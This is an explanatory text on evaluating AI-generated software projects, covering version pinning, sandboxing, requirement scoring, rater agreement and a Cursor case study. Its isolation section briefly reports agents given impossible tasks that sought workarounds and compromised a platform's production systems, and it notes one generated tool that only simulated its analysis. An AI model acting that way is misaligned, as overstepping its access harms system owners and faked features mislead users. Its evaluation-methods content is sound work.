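A project that declares "numpy" without a version number gets whichever version is current when it is installed. NumPy 2.0, released in June 2024, removed some old names, including np.float_. A program that used that name and didn't specify a version would have run in May and could have crashed in July, without any change to its own files. AI-generated code is especially prone to this problem because much of the code in the models' training data was written for older versions.

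Vangala and Malik therefore asked the agents to give an exact version for every package, including indirect dependencies. *Zero2Repo*, whose tasks come from existing open-source projects, similarly fixes the versions of those projects. Evaluators can't add version numbers to a generated project themselves, because that would be repairing it. They can keep the comparison fair by running all the AI systems' projects on the same day or, with some package managers, by ignoring anything released after a chosen date. Once a project is installed, saving a copy of the whole container lets other people run it years later, even if a package is no longer available online.

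A saved copy of the environment shows only that the program worked with the versions in that copy. A customer who installs the project next year will not get the same versions unless the project itself specifies them.

### Why evaluators isolate generated code

Usually, nobody has read a generated project's code before its first run. It could delete files by mistake, fill the disk, or send private data to an outside server. Even installing the project carries some risk, because many packages run their own code during installation. Vangala and Malik point to research on models recommending packages that don't exist, a behavior that has been linked to practical attacks. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install the package.

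A container limits the damage and is easy to delete, but it shares the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine has its own core, which makes it a stronger barrier. Evaluators should keep real passwords and payment details out of the environment, and they can cut off internet access after installation unless the program needs it. Isolation matters even more when an agent is repairing the project. Matter cites a reported case in which agents given impossible tasks looked for workarounds and ended up compromising the production systems of Hugging Face, a major AI platform.

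Isolation can also cause failures. A container normally has no screen, so a correctly written snake game may crash when it tries to open a window. Evaluators can provide a virtual screen, and they can catch most such problems by first running a game they know works.

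## Scoring a running program against its requirements

Researchers mostly score what a running program does on the screen in one of two ways. Some give the whole program a single grade on a short scale, and others mark each requirement as met or not met and report the percentage met.

### Testing one requirement

One of the E2EDev applications is a calculator. Pressing an operator button should add that operator to the display, but if the user presses several in a row, only the last should remain. To test this, a rater clears the display and presses 7, then plus, then times. The display should read "7×". The rater writes down the keys pressed and what appeared, ideally with a screenshot, and marks the requirement as met or not met. The notes let someone else repeat the test.

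A rater who presses only one operator will see it appear and may wrongly mark the requirement as met. Liu and colleagues found that ChatDev's plan for this calculator omitted repeated operators, and its program handled them incorrectly. Self-Collaboration, a system with an analyst, a coder and a tester, included the case in its plan, and the program it produced using GPT-4o passed.

Raters also need a rule about resetting the program between requirements. According to *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements*, an AI agent in Vision2Web runs related tests in one browser session, and each test starts from the state the last one left. This resembles real use and can reveal faults such as a form losing its data when the page reloads, but one early failure can block many later tests. A rater can avoid this by resetting the program for each requirement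 and testing a few longer sequences separately. If a behaviour is random, raters should make the same number of attempts for every AI system, because a rater who tries more times will find more faults.

### One grade for the whole program

MetaGPT's developers graded programs from 1 to 4, and other researchers have adapted their scale. *Empowering Agile-Based Generative Software Development through Human-AI Teamwork* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2024) used grades from 0 to 3 to evaluate AgileGen, which expands a short request into detailed scenarios before writing a web application. *TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used grades from 1 to 4 to evaluate a system that links each requirement to the design and code that implement it.

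| Level | MetaGPT (1–4) | AgileGen (0–3) | TraceDev (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Non-functional | Non-functional, or completely different from the requirements | Does not compile or cannot run |
| Second | Runnable but imperfect | Runs, but "may not meet all workflow requirements" | Runs, but "may not meet most workflow requirements" |
| Third | Nearly perfect | Runs and mostly matches the requirements | Runs and mostly matches the requirements |
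| Highest | Flawless | Flawless, with output exactly as specified | Runs and perfectly satisfies all requirements |

These scales don't need a checklist, but the levels can be hard to tell apart. For example, the invented snake game that met 21 of its 26 requirements fits the second level of AgileGen's scale because it doesn't meet every requirement, and the third because it meets most of them. TraceDev's scale avoids this overlap by replacing "all" with "most". On MetaGPT's scale, the rater has to decide whether a game with no restart option is "nearly perfect".

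A single grade can also hide a serious fault. AgileGen was asked to build a tool that rates the credibility of news articles, but its program only simulated the analysis. Zhang and colleagues considered this reasonable because a real version might need outside services. All 20 AgileGen programs in that test scored 2 or 3, so raters judged that this tool at least mostly met its requirements. A program for practising shooting also scored 2, and one participant complained that it felt more like software for recording training than a game. A checklist would have separated these two problems if it had included an item such as "gives a fabricated article a low rating".

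An average grade doesn't show how many programs failed. On MetaGPT's scale, two programs that don't run and one flawless program average 2, the same as three mediocre programs. It is more informative to publish how many programs received each grade, as Zhang and colleagues did. On the same 20 tasks, they gave a 0 to 15% of the programs generated by ChatDev running on GPT-3.5, a 1 to 55% and a 2 to 30%.

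Percentage improvements in a grade mean very little, because they depend on the number assigned to the lowest level. Chen and colleagues reported that TraceDev's average of 3.66 on one dataset was 48.8% higher than ChatDev's 2.46. If they had numbered the four levels from 0 to 3 instead of 1 to 4, the averages would have been 2.66 and 1.46, an improvement of 82%.

The raters' grades also look generous compared with the programs' test results. On a set of tourism software tasks, TraceDev running on Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 3.60, so at least 60% of the individual grades must have been 4, the grade for a program that satisfied every requirement perfectly. Yet its programs passed only 53.6% of the automatic tests. The tests may have been too strict, since a language model wrote them partly from the original code, which could contain details that the requirements don't mention. The raters also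 graded only ten of the 58 tasks. Even so, they probably missed faults in unusual cases. The two methods sometimes ranked systems differently. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on the same tasks, ChatDev received better grades than MetaGPT (2.90 against 2.46) but passed fewer tests (16.5% against 20.0%).

### The percentage of requirements met

In ProjectDev, a program's score is the percentage of checklist items it meets, or zero if it doesn't start. Each system's average covers 42 programs, three for each of the 14 tasks. The published procedure doesn't define "met", so raters had to decide how to score a feature that works only some of the time.

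Because of the zeros, the average combines two different things:

average score = share of programs that start × average score of those that start.

Nguyen and colleagues also reported the total number of errors from programs that failed to run. If each error stands for one program that didn't start, readers can separate the two parts. The results come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, and are now mainly of historical interest.

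| System | Average score | Errors | Programs that ran, out of 42 | Average score of those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgileCoder | 57.79% | 0 | 42 | 58% |
| ChatDev | 32.79% | 6 | 36 | 38% |
| MetaGPT | 7.73% | 32 | 10 | 32% |

Most of ChatDev's lead over MetaGPT came from MetaGPT programs that didn't start. ChatDev had 3.6 times as many working programs, but they scored only about 1.2 times as high as MetaGPT's working programs. AgileCoder's lead over ChatDev came more from higher scores. It had about 1.2 times as many working programs, and they scored 1.5 times as high. The first step in improving MetaGPT was therefore to fix the crashes, while ChatDev mostly needed to implement more of the requirements.

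The last column is only a rough guide. If one program could produce several errors, then more than ten of MetaGPT's programs ran, and their average score was below 32%. The programs that ran also came from different tasks for each system. MetaGPT's ten may have been mostly easy ones, such as calculators, in which case 32% overstates its ability.

The MetaGPT paper had reported the opposite ranking in 2023. On seven tasks that ProjectDev later reused almost word for word, it gave MetaGPT an average grade of 3.9 out of 4 and ChatDev 2.1. Its MetaGPT programs were generated with GPT-4, a stronger model, but this can't fully explain the difference, because MetaGPT still averaged 2.8 on five tasks with GPT-3.5. With that average, at most two of the five programs can have received the lowest grade, whereas in ProjectDev about three quarters of MetaGPT's programs apparently failed to start.

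Repairs probably explain much of the rest. MetaGPT's developers listed the corrections each program needed, and one Excel program received a 4 even though it had to be corrected for a missing module, which normally stops a Python program from starting. They seem to have graded programs after fixing them, while Nguyen and colleagues gave a zero to any program that didn't start.

The average also depends on which programs the researchers include. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues removed the part of AgileCoder that tracks how files depend on each other, and the score fell to about 23%. This figure excludes 11 cases in which the input became too long for the model. If those cases were 11 of the 42 runs, counting them as zero would lower the score to about 17%.

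Researchers can combine results across projects by averaging the projects' scores, which counts every project equally, or by pooling all the requirements, which gives more weight to projects with longer lists. Suppose a system meets all 11 requirements for ProjectDev's calculator and 15 of the 30 for its brick breaker. The average of the two scores is 75%, but the pooled score is 26 out of 41, or 63%. Vision2Web's official score pools the tests. Averaging is usually better when the length of a list depends more on how its author writes than on how important the program is.

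### How finely the list divides the program

Suppose that snake game A has no animations, visual effects or restart option, but meets the other 23 of the checklist's 26 items, or 88%. If a heading counts only when the game meets every item under it, game A fails the headings for animations and for the end of the game, and scores 8 out of 10, or 80%.

Now suppose game B has everything except the four items about the end of the game. When the snake hits something, it stops, and the player can't restart. Game B meets 22 items, or 85%, but it fails only one heading, so it scores 90% by headings. Game A scores higher than game B if the researchers count items but lower if they count headings, although most players would surely prefer game A.

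Similar reversals occur in real results. In E2EDev, each requirement has an average of 2.9 tests, and Liu and colleagues count a requirement as met only if the program passes all of them. With the language model Qwen2.5-72B, ChatDev met slightly more requirements than GPT-Engineer (43.2% versus 42.1%) but passed slightly fewer tests (57.6% versus 58.8%). Both differences were small but larger than the variation between repeated runs.

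The choice affects the size of a score even more than it affects rankings. ChatDev running on GPT-4o fully met 42.7% of the requirements and passed 58.9% of the tests. Liu and colleagues also report a "balanced score", which gives the requirement figure a weight of 0.6 and the test figure a weight of 0.4:

0.6 × 42.7% + 0.4 × 58.9% ≈ 49.2%.

These weights reflect a judgment that whole requirements matter more. That is reasonable, but no experiment supports 0.6 over 0.7, and the combined score is harder to interpret than either of its parts.

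Other evaluations split programs into many more requirements. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025), three graduate students checked ten projects against a total of 546 requirements, or about 55 per project. E2EDev averages 5.3 per project. One unmet requirement therefore lowers a typical project's score by about 19 percentage points in E2EDev, but only about 2 in the 2025 study. A system's score on one benchmark is thus little help in predicting its score on the other.

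### Partial credit

A yes-or-no mark treats a game that puts food on the snake once in a hundred times like a game with no food. One common remedy is to give half a point for partial success. WebGen-Bench, a benchmark with 101 website descriptions and 647 test cases, has an AI agent use each site and label each case yes, partial or no. *WebGrader* (2026) gives the formula:

score = (number of yes + 0.5 × number of partial) / 647.

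Suppose that a system's websites receive 240 yes, 240 partial and 167 no ratings. With half credit for partial successes, the system scores 55.6%. It would score 37% with no partial credit and 74% with full credit. Half credit can also hide a decline in the number of features that fully work. If a new version receives 220 yes and 280 partial ratings, its score is still 55.6%, even though it has 20 fewer full successes.

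The deeper problem is that "partial" covers very different faults. The human raters in E2EDev instead sorted failures into four types:

| Type of failure | What the rater finds |
|---|---|
| Requirement missing | No sign of the feature in the interface or the code |
| Code inconsistency | A button or field that looks right but has no working code behind it |
| Requirement misaligned | A feature that works differently from the specification, such as a delete button where the requirement was a right-click |
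| Detail mismatch | A feature that mostly works but goes wrong in unusual cases or shows the wrong message |

A user gets nothing from a feature that is missing or has no working code behind it, but may not mind a delete button. The failure types also show what went wrong, which a percentage can't. Of the 166 failures from five systems running on GPT-4o-mini, 110 were detail mismatches. For MetaGPT on the same model, 3 of 54 failures were detail mismatches, and most were features without working code. Giving every imperfect feature half a point would lose this information. Raters have to look at the code to tell some of the types apart, so the sorting goes beyond black-box testing.

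### Essential and optional functions

ProjectDev's score gives every item the same weight. For the calculator, addition counts as much as the option to do another calculation without restarting the program, a feature the checklist labels "optional". The published procedure makes no exception for optional items, so a calculator without this feature loses 9 percentage points.

Equal weights are even harder to defend for the snake game. Game C is complete except that it ignores the arrow keys. If a rater could check everything else, game C would meet 25 of 26 items and score 96%, higher than the 88% for game A, which is playable.

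Researchers could give essential functions more weight. If wᵢ is the weight of item i, and mᵢ is 1 when the program meets the item and 0 when it doesn't, the score becomes

weighted score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Tripling the weight of five items (steering, continuous movement, food, growth, and ending the game when the snake hits a wall) would bring the total weight to 36. Game C, which nobody can steer, would lose 3 points and score 92%. Even with triple weights, it would tie with Game A, which would lose 1 point each for lacking animations, visual effects and a restart option.

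Much larger weights would separate the two games, but it is simpler to report the essential functions on their own. Researchers can choose a few functions without which the program is useless and state how many programs have all of them. The ordinary requirement score can then cover the other requirements. Researchers should choose the essential functions before any system runs, as they do with the checklist.

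### When one failure blocks other requirements

A rater couldn't check all the other items in game C. Without steering, the snake would run straight into the wall, so the rater would rarely see it eat or grow and would never see it hit its own body. At least six other items depend on steering. If the rater marks six of them as failed, the score falls from 96% to 73%.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) shows how much prerequisites can affect a score. Some requirements in its tasks depend on others, so failing one can also mean failing those that depend on it. Human judges found that the two best AI systems met about 29% of the requirements, or about 44% when the judges ignored prerequisites.

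The lower figure is closer to what a user would experience, since a feature that nobody can reach is useless. The higher figure is more useful to a programmer, who might fix the steering in ten minutes and find that everything else works. A rater can provide both by marking unreachable items as "blocked" instead of "not met" and noting which failure blocked them.

### All-or-nothing scoring

The strictest rule counts a project as a success only if it meets every requirement. This suits someone who wants to use a program without repairing it, but the result depends heavily on the length of the list. If a program has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, and the chances are independent, its chance of meeting all n of them is

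0.95ⁿ.

If an AI system has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all of them is 77% for five requirements and 26% for 26. A researcher could therefore make the same system look much worse by splitting the requirements into smaller ones.

Failures tend to cluster in the same requirements, so all-or-nothing scoring lowers scores less than it would if failures were independent. In E2EDev, GPT-Engineer running on Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 69.4% of the tests. With independent failures, it would have passed all the tests for roughly 35% of the requirements, but it did so for 53.8%. All-or-nothing scoring can still make systems hard to compare. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, the two leading systems met all the requirements on only one task, so both would have scored close to zero. The rule also lets a trivial requirement fail a whole project. It is reasonable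 to fail a snake game that ignores the arrow keys, but not one that only lacks visual effects.

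## Raters, disagreement and how many judgements are enough

All these scoring rules depend on a person deciding whether a program meets a requirement, and two people testing the same program can decide differently. If the board in a snake game half hides the score, one rater may mark the score display requirement as met and another as not met.

### Who the raters are

Researchers have used professional testers, developers, students and themselves as raters. Chen and colleagues invited three developers with at least four years of programming experience. For *You Don't Know Until You Click*, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2025) recruited nine testers with one to three years of experience and three senior testers with at least five. Three testers judged each project separately, and a senior tester reviewed their work. The raters in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End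 Software Development* were graduate students. In the study by Kashif and colleagues, two of the authors were the raters.

Experience matters more for some requirements than for others. Anyone can see whether the snake moves in a Snake game, but thinking to press two operators in a row on a calculator takes some training. The testers in the study by Bian and colleagues designed three to five groups of tests for each feature, including unusual cases. Experts can also be inconsistent. Software maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that had been merged.

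Papers don't always make clear who did the rating. Liu and colleagues write in their main text that four domain experts judged the generated projects, but they mention five professional annotators in their appendix and describe the annotators as unpaid master's and PhD students in their ethics statement. These descriptions may partly refer to different tasks, but readers can't tell how much testing experience the raters had.

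### When authors rate their own work

In the study by Kashif and colleagues, the first author guided Cursor through all ten applications, testing each feature along the way, and then two of the authors rated the results. People who have built an application know which buttons to press and in what order, so they may never try what a confused new user would. They may also be unintentionally lenient about a feature that almost works. A high score also reflects well on the authors' own method of guiding Cursor, even though Cursor is another company's product.

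Blinding, which means hiding from raters which system made each program, reduces favouritism. In *SemanticForge* (2025), a study of code generation within existing repositories, 18 professional developers first did practice evaluations, then judged solutions in random order without knowing which system had produced them. With whole projects, the program itself can reveal which system made it. On tourism tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, TraceDev produced about 12 files per program, while ChatDev and MetaGPT each produced about five. TraceDev's developers could easily recognise its programs, so blinding works best with outside raters who don't know the systems.

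Blinding does little when a study evaluates only one system, as with Cursor, because everyone knows what made the programs. Outside raters would help more. Researchers could also give the raters some copies of the programs with deliberate faults and report how many of these faults they catch.

Written instructions can make raters much more consistent. When Liu and colleagues screened existing web applications for E2EDev, five people independently accepted or rejected ten of them. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.47. After they discussed their disagreements and clarified the criteria, it rose to 0.83 in a second round. But raters who follow the same bad instructions can agree and still be wrong. If the instructions tell them to test only one operator at a time, they will all miss a calculator fault that appears only when operators are combined.

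To make verdicts checkable, Bian and colleagues had testers record each step, the program's response and screenshots of important moments, and a senior tester re-ran disputed cases. Kashif and colleagues published screenshots only for the requirements they marked as complete. Documenting those verdicts makes sense if the concern is that raters were too lenient, but a screenshot of a feature working once doesn't show that it works in other cases.

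### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be misleading when nearly everything passes, because two raters who marked items almost at random would still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict.

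Suppose two raters judge 100 requirements:

| | Rater B: met | Rater B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: met | 86 | 5 |
| Rater A: not met | 5 | 4 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. Each marks 91% as met, so by chance they would both say "met" 0.91 × 0.91 = 82.8% of the time and both say "not met" 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.8% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 83.6%, and

κ = (0.900 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.39.

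When verdicts are more evenly split, similar raw agreement gives a much higher kappa. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) cites a study in which two people checked code-quality warnings. They agreed on 91%, with a kappa of 0.82, which implies chance agreement of only about 50%.

Both raters in the example would report that the program meets 91% of its requirements, so the low kappa doesn't mean that the overall score is wrong. But they agreed on only four of the 14 requirements that at least one of them marked as not met. A reader could have some confidence in the 91%, but very little in the list of faults.

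Kappa is also imprecise when there are few failures. For these 100 requirements, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. Researchers should therefore publish the whole two-by-two table, which takes up little space and lets readers calculate whichever agreement statistic they need.

### How much raters agree on generated projects

The best published example is in *DiagEval* (2026), a study of AI agents that test web applications. Two test engineers independently judged 662 cases from generated projects that could be built. They agreed on 611 cases (92.3%), with a kappa of 0.73, and were about equally strict, passing 82.6% and 82.2% of cases. They agreed less about failures. Of the 142 cases that at least one engineer failed, both failed 91 (64%).

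Other studies used different measures, so their results are not directly comparable:

| Study | What people judged | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiagEval* | 662 test cases, pass or fail | 2 test engineers | 92.3%, kappa 0.73 |
| *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* | 546 requirements in 10 projects | 3 graduate students | 78–88% for each pair |
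| Liu and colleagues | Requirements of small web applications | 4 or 5 | Kappa 0.86 |
| Chen and colleagues | Programs for 20 tasks, graded 1 to 4 | 3 developers | Krippendorff's alpha 0.94 |
| *ICAE-Bench* | 200 projects, scored 0 to 100 | 3 graduate annotators | Intraclass correlation 0.22–0.27 |

The students' agreement looks lower than the engineers', but the two groups had different tasks. If the students marked about half of the requirements as met, chance agreement would be 50%, and their 78–88% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.56 to 0.76. In that case, the best student pair may have agreed about as well as the engineers.

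Liu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86, which is less reliable than it looks. Their raters had only five projects in common and divided up the rest. If the kappa was calculated from those five, it covers about 27 requirements, since the benchmark averages 5.3 per project.

Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation measure agreement between grades, and 1 again means perfect agreement. The gap between 0.94 and 0.22 is probably due largely to the questions. Chen and colleagues used only four levels, and raters can easily tell when a program belongs in the lowest because it doesn't run. In *ICAE-Bench*, the 0.22 is for design quality on a 100-point scale. Some of that disagreement arose because some raters gave higher scores overall. Ignoring such differences in strictness raises the figure to 0.37.

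Averaging several raters helps, but slowly. If the intraclass correlation of a single rater is ρ, the reliability of the average of k raters is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With a single-rater reliability of ρ = 0.22, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of only 0.46, and it would take about 14 raters to reach 0.8. Replacing "design quality" with more specific questions would be much cheaper than adding raters.

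An ordinary correlation can hide differences in strictness between raters. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had two people score 450 AI-written functions, translations and summaries from 1 to 5. Their scores for code generation had a correlation of 0.80. But the correlation would be 1 if one rater always gave a point less than the other.

Some studies give no figure for how well raters agreed on whether requirements were met. Kashif and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88, but it measures agreement on sorting code-quality warnings into categories. In *OCTAVE* (2026), a benchmark of browser games, only one person rated each game. The raters couldn't decide whether 66 of the 307 requirements were met. The games met 76% of the rest. Counting all the undecided requirements as failures would lower the figure to 60%, and counting them all as successes would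 raise it to 81%.

### What a consensus hides

Many researchers have raters settle their differences by discussion, or ask a senior colleague to decide. This can correct simple mistakes, such as a rater overlooking a button. But the final verdicts look equally certain whether the raters agreed from the start or initially disagreed on a third of them.

In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two authors graded samples of 237 and 365 answers to questions about software security. Their kappas were only 0.41 and 0.42, and a senior author then resolved the differences. The final grades alone would not show how often the two graders had disagreed. When graders settle differences by discussion, the more senior or confident person may also prevail, even when wrong.

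How raters settle disputes can also change the score. In *DiagEval*, the engineers re-ran and settled the 51 disputed cases. The overall pass rate would have been 86.3% if they had passed all 51 and 78.5% if they had failed them all, assuming they did not change the verdicts they had agreed on.

Researchers should therefore have raters record their verdicts independently before any discussion, and publish how often those verdicts agree. Each rater's agreement with the final verdict is not a substitute, because the raters' own verdicts helped to determine the final one. In the example with 100 requirements, the two raters matched each other 90% of the time but would match the final verdict 95% of the time on average, because each dispute ends in favour of one of them. *Trace2Eval* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents based on real use, reports the two kinds of agreement separately.

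### Raters, projects and repeated runs

Uncertainty in the score comes from the raters, but also from which projects the researchers chose and from chance differences between programs generated from the same prompt.

Chance differences between runs can be large. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, a two-agent system running on Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted each of 50 projects three times. It met about 1,565 requirements in a typical run, but only about half that number (796) in all three runs. It met another 526 in only one run. Some of the variation may come from the AI judge that decided whether each requirement was met.

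Averages over many projects are much steadier than results for single projects, because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. Over three runs of E2EDev's 46 projects with GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the overall requirement score was 2.4 percentage points for ChatDev and 1.3 for GPT-Engineer.

If k raters each judge every program from r runs of p projects, the uncertainty in the average score is roughly

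± 2 √( P²/p + G²/(pr) + S²/k + E²/(prk) ).

P is the standard deviation between projects, G between runs of the same project, and S between raters in overall strictness. E covers the raters' remaining inconsistency on individual programs. More projects reduce every term except the S term, which only more raters can reduce. More runs reduce only the G and E terms.

The table below assumes that P is 30 percentage points, G is 18, S is 4 and E is 8. G is slightly higher than ChatDev's results on E2EDev imply, and S and E are guesses.

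| Projects | Runs | Raters | Program reviews | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 14 | ±21 points |
| 14 | 1 | 2 | 28 | ±20 points |
| 14 | 3 | 1 | 42 | ±19 points |
| 42 | 1 | 1 | 42 | ±14 points |
| 42 | 1 | 2 | 84 | ±12 points |

Under these assumptions, 42 reviews are far more useful when spread over 42 projects than over three runs of 14 projects. A second rater barely narrows the range but is needed to measure how much raters disagree.

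Repeated runs become more valuable when the same raters compare two systems on the same projects, because the effects of rater strictness and project difficulty then mostly cancel out, but variation between runs does not.

### How much work a realistic study takes

Suppose researchers compare three AI systems on 30 projects, each with 20 requirements, and run every system twice on each project. This produces 180 programs. Two raters each check every requirement in every program, which makes 3,600 judgements per rater.

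| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write and check the requirements | 3.5 hours per project | 105 |
| Train the raters | 8 hours each | 16 |
| Install and start the programs | 15 minutes each, done once | 45 |
| Judge the requirements | 2 minutes each, for each rater | 240 |
| Settle disagreements | 8% of requirements, 10 minutes each | 48 |
| Total | | 454 |

This is more than 11 weeks of full-time work. The 3.5 hours is the average that Liu and colleagues report for preparing an E2EDev project, including writing automatic tests. The 8% is close to the disagreement rate in *DiagEval*. The other figures are guesses, and the total depends most on the time per judgement. If raters needed five minutes per judgement to test unusual cases and save screenshots, judging alone would take 600 hours. With 55 requirements per project instead of 20, and two minutes for each, the total would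 be about 960 hours.

The researchers could save time by having the second rater judge only a random quarter of the programs. This reduces the total to about 328 hours and still lets them estimate agreement. They could use the 126 hours saved to judge about 12 more projects, which would make the average score more precise than a second opinion on every program would.

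## One evaluation from start to finish: ten applications built with Cursor

In April 2026, Kashif and colleagues published a study of whether a person using the code editor Cursor could build large applications, and how well designed the code would be. Their ten applications had an average requirement score of 91%, which is a result for a person working with Cursor rather than Cursor alone.

### The pilot

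The researchers began with descriptions from SoftwareDev, a set of tasks from MetaGPT's developers. The resulting programs had fewer than 1,000 lines each. Of the study's two static analysis tools, SonarQube found some naming problems and unused code in these programs, and CodeScene found nothing significant. The researchers needed bigger programs to study design problems.

They then wrote eight descriptions of their own and built the projects without a fixed plan, prompting Cursor and responding to whatever it produced. As the projects grew, they failed to run or had serious logical errors, and didn't fully meet their descriptions.

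Kashif and colleagues blamed the unplanned prompting and designed a stricter procedure. They may well be right, but the pilot can't confirm this because they never tried both methods on the same descriptions. They also published no requirement scores for the eight pilot projects, so readers can't tell how much the new procedure helped.

### Building one feature at a time

For the main study, the first author drafted ten new descriptions, and two co-authors reviewed them. The first author then built all ten applications with Cursor in four phases, without writing any code by hand:

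1. Planning. The author gave Cursor the description and told it to plan before writing code. The two then settled on programming languages and frameworks, with either side making the first suggestion.
2. Requirements. Cursor wrote two files. One, requirements.md, listed the parts of the system and what each had to do. The other, tasklist.md, divided the work into features that a person could test separately. The author corrected both files where needed.
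3. Implementation. Cursor set up a bare project with a database connection and a test screen, then added one feature at a time. For each feature, it wrote the server and database code first. Once the author had tested that code, Cursor built the screens. The author tried the finished feature by hand and sent back error messages and screenshots until it worked.
4. Review. The author tested the whole application against requirements.md and asked Cursor to add missing features and fix faults. In one case, the author reported that the preview of a form didn't match the real form, and attached pictures of both.

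The ten applications were two mobile apps, four web applications and four utility tools. They averaged 16,965 lines of code, 114 files and 30 external packages. They were this large partly because the researchers included only projects with at least 8,000 lines. The study therefore shows that a person can build applications of this size with Cursor, but it doesn't measure how often an attempt succeeds.

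Kashif and colleagues don't report how many prompts or hours of work each application took. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether using Cursor was faster than writing the applications by hand.

### The verdicts

Two authors ran each application, tried every item in its requirements.md file and marked it "Complete" or "Incomplete". They marked an item incomplete if the feature was missing or if a logical error kept it from working properly. They then resolved disagreements by consensus and saved screenshots of the completed items.

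| Application | Lines of code | Score | Requirements met (smallest numbers that fit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV builder | 26,798 | 86.4% | 19 of 22 |
| Vocabulary app | 11,066 | 84.6% | 11 of 13 |
| Online shop | 14,644 | 88.5% | 23 of 26 |
| Job applications | 15,312 | 89.5% | 17 of 19 |
| Chart maker | 9,391 | 92.9% | 13 of 14 |
| WordPress form plugin | 8,594 | 92.9% | 13 of 14 |
| Blog | 15,071 | 95.2% | 20 of 21 |
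| Social app | 12,545 | 96.2% | 25 of 26 |
| Learning management system | 27,720 | 93.3% | 14 of 15 |
| Point-of-sale system | 28,505 | 93.9% | 31 of 33 |

The paper gives counts only for the blog and the social app. The other counts in the last column are inferred from the percentages. For example, the vocabulary app's score fits 11 out of 13, but also 22 out of 26.

In the social app, users could upload images, publish posts, comment, react and manage their friends. The app had no way to edit a published post, which was its one incomplete requirement. The blog let an author build a post from blocks, preview it and publish it, but its text editor offered bold and italic formatting without displaying it properly.

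Kashif and colleagues count 16 incomplete requirements, of which 11 were missing and 5 had logical errors. But their percentages imply at least 17 failures among at least 203 requirements. Either a published figure is wrong or they left at least one failure out of their classification. Counting the items in the ten requirements files and the verdicts on them would settle the matter.

The discrepancy hardly affects the result. The pass rate across all 203 requirements is 91.6% with 17 failures and 92.1% with 16. The discrepancy is most likely a clerical error, since the paper has other small inconsistencies, such as giving the form plugin 22 files in one place and 27 in another.

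The large number of missing features among the failures is more puzzling. The first author had already tested each application against the same list, and a missing edit button should be easier to notice than a subtle fault. Perhaps Cursor couldn't add these features when asked, or the author decided to stop. The author may also have overlooked them. If so, the final evaluation could have missed some failures too, especially those that appear only in unusual situations.

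### A person and a tool, after correction

Unlike the systems that Nguyen and colleagues tested, Cursor had help from a person who tried each feature and asked for corrections. The 91% is therefore a score for Cursor and that person together, after repairs. It isn't comparable with scores for systems that work unaided, and it doesn't show how well Cursor did on its first attempts. The researchers could have measured that by recording a verdict on each feature before sending any feedback.

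The pattern of failures also suggests that repairs shaped the scores. If the smallest counts are right, every application ended up with one, two or three failures, even though the lists ranged from 13 to 33 items. If each requirement had independently had the same 8% chance of failing, about two of the ten applications would have had no failures, and the scores would have varied more, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points instead of 4. With only ten applications, this could be chance. But it could also have happened because the author kept asking for corrections until only a few faults remained, in which case the 91% partly reflects when the author chose to stop.

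No application met every requirement, so an all-or-nothing score would be 0 out of 10. That would be harsh for a social app that lacks only an edit function, but a customer who needed all ten applications to match their specifications would still have to fix each one.

Cursor drafted the requirements file, so any requirement it left out stayed missing unless the first author added it. Kashif and colleagues don't report how many items the first author changed. The same file guided the building, the repairs and the final verdicts, so a missing requirement would never lower the score, even if a real customer would quickly notice the omission.

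The lists are also short for programs of this size. On the smallest counts, there is one requirement for every 836 lines of code, and the learning management system has 15 for its 27,720 lines. The ProjectDev checklist for a snake game has 26. A requirement in the Cursor study can therefore cover a lot of behaviour, and a rater may have tried only the most obvious part of it. A longer list could have raised or lowered the score. The blog's editor would have received credit for everything except bold and italics, but raters might also have found faults in features they marked as complete.

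The score is also weak evidence of how easily the applications can be installed. The first author set up the development environment by hand so that the projects would run, and the paper doesn't describe a test in a clean environment. A customer might have trouble starting an application that met 96% of its requirements on the author's machine.

No one can attribute the result to a particular language model either, because the author used Cursor's automatic setting, which chooses a model for the user. According to Cursor's documentation, the pool of models changes over time. A company representative said in the forum thread *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?* that Cursor keeps no public list of them. Other researchers can reuse the ten descriptions and follow the same steps, but they can't be sure of using the same models. The author could have avoided this by selecting a fixed model.

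### How precise is the 91%?

The ten scores have a mean of 91.3% and a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the mean is

91.3 ± 2.26 × 3.9 / √10 ≈ 91.3 ± 2.8,

or about 88.5% to 94.1%. The factor 2.26 comes from Student's t distribution and allows for the small number of projects. With hundreds of projects, it would be close to 1.96.

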